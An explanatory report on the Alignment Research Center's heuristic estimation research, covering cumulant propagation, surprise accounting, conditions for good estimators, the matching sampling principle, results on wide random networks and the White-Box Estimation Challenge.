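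ARC wants its estimates to follow from structure, which excludes sampling. One of its examples is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each of the 20 digits is 4.5, so the guess for the sum is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the guess to 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which lowers it to 90 again. Each calculation changes the guess only for the digit calculated. A statistician who saw a long run of sevens would also raise the guess for each remaining digit, but a deductive estimator would keep that guess at 4.5 without a reason to expect sevens.

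A run of correct answers from a neural network is evidence that some structure makes the network work, but does not identify that structure. Christiano and colleagues want to base the estimate on the structure itself. They concede that 1,000 successful random tests are more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because testing carries no risk of leaving out a key consideration.

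### Mean, covariance and cumulant propagation

An estimator can apply the presumption of independence to a network by carrying a few summary numbers forward from each step of the computation to the next. Christiano and colleagues describe this for circuits that add and multiply, with independent Gaussian inputs of mean 0 and variance 1.

Mean propagation tracks only averages. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so additions cause no new error. For a product, the method multiplies the averages, which can give the wrong answer. If z is one of the inputs, the method estimates the average of z · z as 0 · 0 = 0, although the true average is 1.

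Covariance propagation fixes this by also tracking how pairs of quantities vary together. It uses the exact rule

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance of z with itself is its variance, 1, so the estimate for z · z is now correct. But the next step may require the covariance of that product with another quantity, and this covariance depends on three quantities at once. The method estimates this covariance by treating the three quantities as jointly Gaussian, because averages and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution.

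The first cumulant of a distribution is its mean and the second is its covariance. The third measures how three quantities vary together beyond what their means and covariances imply, and higher cumulants do the same for larger groups. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero. Cumulant propagation calculates cumulants up to some order and sets the rest to zero, so it extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups.

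Tracking more cumulants takes more computation. A circuit with 1,000 gates has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. An argument can therefore be a list of the covariances or cumulants that matter, and the estimator treats all others as zero. If someone later shows that another one matters, the estimator adds it to the list.

The same approach works for a ReLU neuron. If its weighted sum is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is

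μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. When μ is 0, this is about 0.4σ. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 whose inputs are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs are unrelated, the sum has variance 2² + 1² = 5, so σ is 2.24 and the average output is 0.89. If someone points out that the inputs have a covariance of 0.5, the variance drops to 5 − 4 · 0.5 = 3 and the estimate to 0.69. A proof that knows nothing about the covariance has to allow for any value from −1 to 1, so it can only place the average output between 0.40 and 1.20.

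Errors appear when one neuron feeds another, because the output of a ReLU is not Gaussian. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(a − 1), where x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. What is the average of b?

| What the estimator tracks | Estimated average of b |
|---|---|
| Means only | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.046 |
| Means, variances and the third cumulant (first-order correction) | 0.085 |
| Exact answer | 0.083 |

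Tracking means and variances gives only about half the true value. Half the time a is exactly zero, and otherwise it has a long tail of positive values, so it exceeds 1 by a wide margin more often than a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would. The third cumulant measures this lopsidedness. The example is unusually hard, because a neuron that adds up many unrelated inputs of similar size has a total input that is close to Gaussian. Experiments are needed to measure how accurate these estimates are for whole networks.

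### An estimate for networks that find the largest number

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied the presumption of independence to the kind of transformer that Gross and colleagues studied. (The study of group operations described earlier is by a different Wu.) The network reads ten different numbers from 1 to 64 and outputs a probability for each possible answer. Wu estimated its soft accuracy, the average probability it gives to the correct answer. There are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible input sequences, far too many to check one by one.

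The estimator follows the computation forward, separately for each possible value of the largest number. It represents every uncertain quantity by ten values, the averages of the lowest tenth of its distribution, the next tenth and so on. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each possible last number, it works out how the attention scores are distributed, both for the largest number and for a random other number. Apart from the rounding into tenths, this step is exact.
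2. It combines the scores into attention weights, treating the scores of the ten positions as independent.
3. It adds up the contributions to each of the 64 output scores, treating them as independent. It also treats the attention that a number receives as independent of that number's effect on the output.
4. It converts the output scores into the probability of the correct answer, again treating them as independent, and takes the average.

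Some of these assumptions are false. For instance, attention rises steeply with the size of a number, so the attention a number receives and its effect on the output both depend on that number. Gabriel Wu nevertheless estimated the soft accuracy of a fully trained network at 0.99992, when the true value was 0.99990. The calculation took about three seconds.

A second test used 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every weight. The estimates tended to follow the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten values per distribution consistently lowered the estimates. The error for the undamaged network is therefore small partly because that network works well, and a true value just below 1 leaves little room for error. The draft reports that the method had few adjustable settings and was not designed around its performance on these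 networks, which makes a lucky fit less likely.

| Method | Task and measure | True value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic estimate of Gabriel Wu | ten numbers, soft accuracy, one network | 0.99990 | 0.99992 |
| Cubic proof of Gross and colleagues | four numbers, accuracy, average of 151 networks | 0.9992 | at least 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic proof of Gross and colleagues | four numbers, accuracy, average of 151 networks | 0.9992 | at least 0.702 |

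The comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differ, and because the proofs by Gross and colleagues give certainty that the estimate does not. According to ARC, the estimate roughly follows the cubic proof. Like that proof, it multiplies out the network's matrices, so its accuracy does not show whether an estimate can stay accurate without those multiplications.

### Surprise accounting

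Someone who adds enough special assumptions can make an estimate match any result. ARC therefore needs a way to tell a good explanation from one that merely fits. The post by Jacob Hilton that argued against proofs for large networks also proposes a measure, called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit, and ten heads in a row have ten. The explanation's own surprise counts how often something in it had to turn out a particular way for no apparent reason.

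Hilton's example is a Boolean circuit with two halves that take the same eight inputs and a final gate that combines their outputs. The gates look randomly chosen, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for every input. Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The easiest thing to notice is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE if at least one of its inputs is TRUE. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE for 3/4 of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 · log₂(4/3) = 106.25 bits.

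The NOT gates, which turn TRUE into FALSE and FALSE into TRUE, also follow a pattern. Where the inputs enter the circuit, a NOT gate appears in exactly one of the two halves. In all later layers, the halves have their NOT gates in the same places. This pattern covers 15 pairs of positions and takes 15 bits to describe. It makes corresponding values in the two halves tend to be opposites, but if the other gates are random, this tendency weakens by half with each layer. By the last gate, the correlation is only −0.125. The estimated chance of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125, which is barely enough to justify the extra bits.

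The last part of the explanation is that each AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other, which takes one bit for each of the seven pairs. By De Morgan's law, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One half therefore always computes the opposite of the other, so at least one of them must be TRUE.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
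|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The surprise of the explanation corresponds to the length of a proof, and the surprise that remains corresponds to how loose the proof's bound is. Gross and colleagues had to plot length and tightness on separate axes, but the two surprises are both measured in bits, so they can be added. The 256 bits at the start match the 256 cases that a brute-force proof would check. The last explanation is a proof, while the two in the middle are only estimates. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation would probably still be an estimate that treats the output as random.

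A single total is also something a computer can minimise. ARC proposes starting with a general explanation that has many adjustable parameters and tuning them by gradient descent while the network is training.

One objection is that the number of bits depends on an arbitrary choice of alternatives. Specifying the last gate takes one bit only because Hilton counted two possible gates. With four equally likely types of gate, it would take two bits, the seven pairs would take 14, and the final total would be 31 instead of 23. The ranking stays the same in this example, but the designer of the circuit knew which gates were possible, and nobody has such a list for a trained network.

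Hilton's post partly answers this by comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. In the example, Hilton filled in one half at random and derived the other from it, so any further pattern would be accidental. When the total matches the optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, Gabriel Wu's draft suggests a limit of roughly one bit per parameter, or about 8,500 bits for the network that finds the largest of ten numbers. Wu had not done the full accounting but strongly suspected that the explanation exceeded the limit. A good estimate therefore does not by itself show that the explanation behind it is good by this measure.

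The measure also resembles the minimum description length principle, which prefers the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and, with its help, the data. Hilton acknowledges a close similarity to a related statistical score, the Bayesian information criterion, which balances a model's fit against its number of parameters. Surprise accounting differs in what it treats as an explanation. "The output is always TRUE" describes the circuit's 256 outputs very briefly, but it doesn't explain why these particular gates should produce them. Surprise accounting counts the facts about the gates toward the total, then considers what an estimator can deduce from them.

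Description length is not a perfect measure of how surprising the explanation is either. Christiano and colleagues considered subtracting an argument's length from the logarithm of the probability it gives to the result. They rejected this exact formula because some steps of an argument are coincidences and others are routine.

### What should a good estimator satisfy?

Surprise accounting compares explanations, but it presupposes a program that turns any explanation into a sensible estimate. Christiano and colleagues list six conditions for such a program:

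- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- If someone proves that X is at least 0, a matching argument keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change an estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments does not change it either.
- If no argument relates X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

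Two of the conditions are informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant, or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that satisfied all six conditions.

Cumulant propagation fails the condition about proofs, because it can give a negative estimate for a square. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Y has a covariance of 0.9 with X and with Z, and nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. The estimator sets it to 0 and finds that the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

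1 + 4 + 1 − 4 · 0.9 − 4 · 0.9 + 2 · 0 = −1.2.

The average of a square cannot be negative. If X and Z both follow Y closely, they must be related to each other, so a better guess for their covariance is 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. Christiano and colleagues know how to make such repairs for covariances, but every repair they know for higher cumulants increases computation exponentially. Replacing every impossible negative estimate with 0 would discard information and break the rule about sums.

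Work published in 2024 looked for a further condition that could guide the search. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) starts from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects its estimate to rise after the next argument, it should raise the estimate now. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a part of that set. The condition is then

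G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, an estimator given only the digit of √101 has an estimate of 90.5. Its prediction of what its estimate will be once it is also given the digit of √102 should be 90.5 too. Probability theory has the same rule for ordinary averages, called the law of iterated expectations.

A program could satisfy this condition by recognising questions about its own future estimates and answering them with its current estimate, without getting any better at other questions. The condition is also hard to use in designing an estimator, because even its simplest cases involve the estimator's own code.

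ARC therefore tried a condition called accuracy, which tests the estimator's errors over many expressions from a stated distribution. The errors should be uncorrelated with any helpful quantity X that an argument introduces. If the estimates tend to be too low when X is high, the estimator is underusing X. Linear regression, the standard way of fitting a weighted sum to data, produces estimates with this property.

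Two problems led ARC to reject accuracy as the right condition. The first concerns the average product of many related Gaussian variables, which equals a sum with one term for each way of pairing up the variables. Different arguments may calculate different terms of this sum. ARC proved that finding the exact regression weights for combining two such partial sums is as hard as solving 3-SAT, the logic problem used to show that verification is hard. It conjectures that no other efficient method can combine them accurately either.

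Accuracy also conflicts with common sense for the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. It can be estimated from the row totals, the column totals, or the total of the whole table. If both rows are (1, 0), these estimates are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the true permanent is 0. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-table estimate gives 0, which is correct here and reasonable in general, but this formula does not satisfy accuracy over any natural distribution of tables. Regression satisfies accuracy but can give a negative permanent for a table without negative entries.

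ARC still considers the rules about sums and proofs sound, but they are too permissive, because some estimators obey both and still behave unreasonably. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), studies the rules for Boolean circuits. By late 2024, ARC had shifted most of its effort to modelling the statistics of a network's activations directly. It had no accepted definition of a good heuristic estimator, so each estimate has to be judged by its own results.

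### Is there always a reason to find?

Heuristic estimation assumes that whenever an estimate is badly wrong, there is some structure an argument could point out that the estimate left out. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. In the version given in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. If the principle were false, a network could behave in a striking way for no reason that any argument could capture, and the estimate would still be wrong after a thorough search for structure.

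The evidence comes mostly from mathematics. In 1853, Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. An explanation that came many decades later is that, heuristically, the two remainders should balance if powers of primes are counted too. Squares of odd primes always leave a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues also sampled from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard.

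Not everyone accepts that these examples point to a single theory. A researcher who spent about three months at ARC became convinced that statistics and logic are separate subjects, and that arguments like the one about twin primes just happen to involve both. On this view, independence is often a good guess in number theory, as in many other fields, but no common formal system explains why.

The researcher later partly withdrew the criticism because of the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit never outputs a certain pattern, although a random function would almost certainly produce it for some input. The reason may be statistical, such as a large excess of OR gates, which favour ones over zeros. It may also be logical. If a circuit tests cases of a mathematical theorem and outputs 1 only when one of them fails, only the truth of the theorem explains why it never outputs 1. A full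 account of circuit behaviour would need both kinds of reason, so it makes sense after all to look for a theory that combines them.

Other parts of the criticism remained. Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without the secret key, so no method can find every reason. The researcher also thought the twin primes were a misleading introduction to the subject, and that ARC should spend less time on universal questions about logic and more on experiments with particular systems.

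## How accurate are heuristic estimates in tests?

Researchers can check a heuristic estimate against the true value and compare it with Monte Carlo sampling, even though there is no accepted definition of a good heuristic estimator. ARC's estimates now outperform sampling for some networks with random weights, but ARC has no general method for trained networks.

### The matching sampling principle

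In November 2025, ARC proposed a standard called the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for every kind of network, there is a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time, if given a suitable explanation of the network's structure.

To state this exactly, let M be the network's architecture and θ its weights. The network's input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and the goal is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

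- G takes at most a constant factor longer than running the network 1/ε² times.
- The squared error of G, averaged over random contexts, satisfies

  E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. For ε = 0.01, sampling uses 10,000 runs and has an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the output's variance.

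The context is included so that the estimator can't just copy the average output from the explanation. A short explanation can't list a separate answer for every context, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

ARC defines "mechanistic" only informally. As in the square-root example, the estimator cannot assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple argument puts a network's average output over all n-bit inputs at 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A mechanistic estimate rises only to 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1. Similarly, if two neurons inside the network are correlated on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator cannot assume that they are correlated on others. It can still choose at random which parts of the network to examine closely, as long as it doesn't treat them as typical of the rest.

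This rule excludes useful evidence, but a mechanistic estimator might still keep up with sampling by using the structure that explains a network's behavior. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output looks like 0.5 but is actually 0.49. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, the no-coincidence principle implies that some structure explains it. Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output. Given that explanation, the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average.

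With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the combinations and assume that the others are split evenly between 0 and 1. If the circuit's outputs look like coin flips, the typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because this improvement is small, ARC asks only that estimators match sampling in general, though it expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure.

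### Why the principle is still a conjecture

Nobody has proved the principle, and nobody can fully formalise it until "mechanistic" has a definition. It is also a bold claim, since it implies, for example, that a program could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules and the networks' weights, without having them play.

ARC tried to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with a stricter numerical test. The squared error of sampling with N runs is proportional to 1/N. Adding up these errors for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives an infinite total, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, which would make it slightly better than sampling. AI systems could then search for estimators with this property without a definition of "mechanistic".

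On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture is very likely false. They had found estimators with a finite total for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to one version of the general claim, which they verified in Lean. Some refined forms of sampling also pass the test, which is another weakness. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which does not require an estimator to do better than sampling. But it makes a simple formal version of the principle less likely.

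### Problems with random parameters

ARC has made the most progress on problems whose parameters are random. These parameters need no explanation, because training has not given them any structure. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that are competitive with sampling on three such problems, including estimating the share of true-false assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula and estimating the permanent of a random matrix.

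The third problem is to estimate what share of all directions in n dimensions lies within 90 degrees of every one of k randomly chosen directions. ARC's estimator handles the k directions one at a time. It starts with the constant function 1 and multiplies it by a function that is 1 within 90 degrees of the first direction and 0 elsewhere. It then replaces the product with the best-fitting polynomial of limited degree, and repeats both steps for each remaining direction. The estimate is the average of the last polynomial. A larger computing budget allows higher-degree polynomials, which fit better.

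### Estimating the output of a random network

The most detailed test so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain networks of weighted sums and non-linear functions described at the start. (Wilson Wu, of this paper, is a different person from Gabriel Wu, who built the estimator for networks that find the largest of ten numbers.) Each network has n inputs, n outputs, and L hidden layers of n neurons. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/n.

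The task is to estimate the average of each output of one particular network, given its weights, when the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A formula for random networks would not help, because the average output over all such networks is 0.

The method is cumulant propagation up to a chosen order K:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. All means are 0, all variances are 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
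2. At each set of weights, it calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no new error. For example, if the layer's inputs have means μ and covariances Σ, the sums have means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ, where W contains the weights and Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, it approximates the cumulants of the outputs from those of the sums.
4. After the last set of weights, it returns the estimated means.

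The third step uses a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables. For a sum z with mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion of the ReLU begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − …

If two such sums are jointly Gaussian with covariance C, the covariance of the two ReLU outputs is

0.25C + 0.080C² + …

For C = 0.1, the first term gives 0.025 and the exact answer is about 0.026, so dropping the other terms causes little error. In a random network of large width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so the dropped terms become negligible as n grows.

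The approximation fails when both sums belong to the same neuron. Then C is 1, and the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341. This error stays the same however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate treatment for cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, with Hermite expansions of powers of the ReLU as well as of the ReLU itself. They call the resulting quantities power cumulants. At K = 2, the method calculates each neuron's variance with the exact formula for a Gaussian sum and approximates only the covariances between different neurons. When K is odd, it also tracks one number from the next order, which at K = 1 is the total variance of all the neurons in a layer.

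Higher orders need a lot of memory. At width 256, the table of third-order cumulants has 256³ = 16.8 million entries, and the fourth-order table has 4.3 billion. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues store the largest table in factorised form, as a combination of smaller pieces. This reduces memory and computation by roughly a factor of n without changing the estimate.

Researchers had formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output by 1999, and several teams later extended them to covariances. Wu and colleagues extended this method to any order and analysed its error.

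### What the theorem guarantees

Sampling needs 1/ε² runs, each of which multiplies by matrices with n² entries, so it takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the factorised method takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The weights are random, and the error is an average over them, so the estimate for an individual network can be worse.
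- The activation functions are polynomials. A ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to it.
- The target ε² is at most of order 1/n², which at width 256 corresponds to roughly 65,000 samples or more. For less demanding targets, they prove only that the basic method matches sampling up to a constant factor.
- The target does not shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

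The advantage comes from how the error depends on the width n. Tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. Sampling would need about nᴷ runs to match this, which takes about nᴷ⁺² operations, while the factorised method takes about nᴷ operations for K of 3 or more. In principle, this reduces the number of operations by a factor of n², or 65,536 at width 256. The theorem guarantees only a factor of n because the target error may be slightly too small for one order to reach, and using the next order takes about n times as many operations.

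These formulas leave out constants, which can be large and grow with depth, so the theorem does not establish how wide a network must be before the method has the advantage.

### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. They estimated the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs, and compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations each used.

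At width 256, their results were:

| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | better at low orders, worse at K = 4 |

Here "1,000 times better" means a squared error 1,000 times smaller for the same computation, or equivalently the same error with a thousandth of the computation. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, was only 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling. The heuristic method also worked with two other activation functions, and its advantage was larger for rare events.

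The squared error fell with width, as the theorem predicts. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment of repeated neurons and the extra number for odd K, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. The presumption of independence was therefore not enough, and the estimator also had to account for the one case where independence obviously fails, the relation between a neuron and itself.

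The main weakness of these estimates is that they become less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. At that rate, doubling the number of layers makes the squared error 8 times as large when K = 3 and 16 times as large when K = 4, while sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Errors build up from layer to layer in these estimates, as they do in proofs, although much more slowly than in interval bounds.

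The comparison also counts operations rather than running time. In the current programs, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, so reducing the number of operations does not yet reduce the running time by as much. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC then invited others to improve on its methods, launching a competition with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, to estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, but acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper.

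According to the rules in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, an entry's score is its squared error on the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, down to a minimum share. Lower scores are better. The organisers changed the networks twice:

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 68 billion |
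| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 272 billion |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 trillion |

In each round, the budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a move to 32 layers, which favoured sampling. The best methods in phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers therefore made the networks wider and shallower for phase 2, to give cumulant methods a better chance. If the error is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, this change divides the error by 512 at K = 3. Phase 2 closed to submissions on 17 October 2026.

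The most detailed account of phase 1 is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), in which a participant summarised other participants' write-ups with the help of a language model. The table shows some of the results from the public leaderboard, in units of 10⁻⁷. The prizes depend instead on a rerun with new networks.

| Participant | Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
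| ednacob | not published | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Team Puffi | designed inputs, corrected with cumulants | 1.89 | 0.91 |
| kaileh57 | designed inputs | 2.09 | 0.97 |
| mliston | sampling, corrected with cumulants | 12.2 | 1.33 |
| organisers' comparison | plain sampling | 6.47 | 6.47 |
| Team Puffi | cumulants only | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| keenanpepper | learned rule for passing on means and covariances | 150 | 19.5 |

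The "designed inputs" replace random draws with a fixed set of directions. This works because the networks add no constants, so doubling the input doubles the output and only the direction has to be chosen carefully. A popular design has 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each direction, which makes 66,048 in total. Any two directions from different groups are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 1/16 or −1/16. kaileh57 proved, for an idealised infinitely wide network, that no other fixed set of this size with non-negative weights could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%. Most entries of this type also save computation by skipping neurons that rarely switch on.

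These methods use the weights to save work, but they are not mechanistic in ARC's sense because they assume that the inputs they test are representative.

Team Puffi's pure cumulant method replaces the full table of fourth-order cumulants with a compressed summary. At layer 32, its error was 77% lower than the error of Wu and colleagues' factorised method at K = 3, and 48% lower than that method's error at K = 4. Its error was still about eight times as large as the error of designed inputs on the same 30 networks.

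Cumulants were more useful when combined with sampling. Team Puffi calculated them for the first nine layers and compared the results with the averages from its designed inputs. It then used the difference to correct the final estimate. This reduced the squared error by 17.6% on average and improved the estimate for 34 of 50 networks.

The cumulant methods seem to fall behind mainly because small errors accumulate over 32 layers. In an analysis by the participant trim_qewas, 95% of the error at each layer was carried forward from the previous one. To test what would happen without this build-up, keenanpepper supplied the true means and covariances at every layer. The resulting estimate had 4.7 times less error than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic, though no real estimator has access to these true values.

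Which method is more accurate also depends on the compute budget. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling on the same small budget, enough for about 512 runs at width 256. At that width, the two were about equally accurate at 32 layers. At width 1,024, the analytic method remained more accurate until at least 48 layers. But sampling keeps improving as the budget grows, unlike an analytic method of fixed order. trim_qewas found that with 64 times the contest's budget, the best mixture of the two would give no weight to the analytic estimate.

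The best phase 1 entry has no published explanation. Its squared error is about a fifth of Team Puffi's, and below the limit that kaileh57 proved for fixed sets of inputs. It may use a new idea, but two entries with even lower errors disappeared from the leaderboard when the organisers recalculated the scores.

Phase 1 does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that the best possible estimator match plain sampling. The designed inputs beat plain sampling by a wide margin, so they set a higher standard. But the contest shows that known mechanistic methods do not match even plain sampling for deep networks at a large budget. It is an open problem whether any mechanistic method can do so as the number of layers grows without limit, even for random weights.

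### Trained networks

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be to update the estimator as training changes the weights. Hilton expects this to be much harder, and Alignment Research Center says that producing good estimates for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models".

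Training can create the relations that cumulant propagation leaves out. For example, let x and y be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z = xy. Any two of the three are independent, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances estimates the average of xyz as 0, when xyz is always 1. Such relations are unlikely to matter much in a wide random network, but training may produce a network that depends on them.

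ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer. The first set of weights is random, and only the second is trained. ARC approximates the network's final weighted sum by a polynomial in the inputs, and the explanation contains the polynomial's coefficients. ARC believes a program could collect these coefficients during training. The cumulants of the final sum are then an infinite series in the coefficients. As of November 2025, ARC could add up enough of this series by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, but it had no efficient method for less extreme cases.

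For a chain of matrices without ReLUs, Hilton and colleagues' estimator of the output's covariance beats sampling even for the worst possible weights. Gabriel Wu's estimate for the transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers was close to the true value, but it relied on knowing the algorithm that this particular network had learned.

An estimate can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by adjusting its weights to reduce an estimated error, without running either network on sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the estimator has good guarantees only for random weights, so it may become less accurate as training changes them. Earlier, in 2022, Fischer and colleagues used means and covariances in a similar way to train small networks on tasks such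 as reading handwritten digits.

To handle trained networks in general, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a part that still looks random. The estimator would treat only the random-looking part the way it treats the weights of a random network. Nobody yet knows how to find the structured part or represent it in a form an estimator can use. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

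Winer's best guess is that a good explanation is a kind of compression. For example, a short program with the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determines every weight of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. But computing the weights this way means repeating the whole training run, so the explanation might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

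### The distance to a language model

The obstacle to using these methods on language models may be trained weights and attention rather than depth. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers and a width of 768, has the same ratio of depth to width as the networks in phase 2, but its weights are trained and its attention heads multiply activations by one another. In November 2025, ARC listed even transformers with random weights as a possible future project. Hilton writes that ARC is "a long way" from training frontier models with mechanistic estimates.

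Real inputs are another obstacle, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of text that people send to a chatbot. The results on random networks all assume Gaussian inputs, whose cumulants are known exactly. ARC proposes to learn the input distribution from examples and analyse only the network mechanistically, because training may have shaped the weights to look good to the people testing them, while nothing has shaped the inputs that way.

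In simple cases this combination needs fewer examples than sampling. Suppose a function squares its input x, which is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean whose true value is 1. Averaging x² over T examples gives an expected squared error of 6/T. Using the same examples to estimate the mean of x, and then calculating the average of x² from the Gaussian formula, reduces the error to about 4/T. This works because one number, the mean, describes everything unknown about the inputs. By June 2026, ARC had spent very little time on realistic inputs, and Winer described the problem as a series of technical questions that ARC had not yet addressed.

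## What happens with rare, adversarial or hidden failures?

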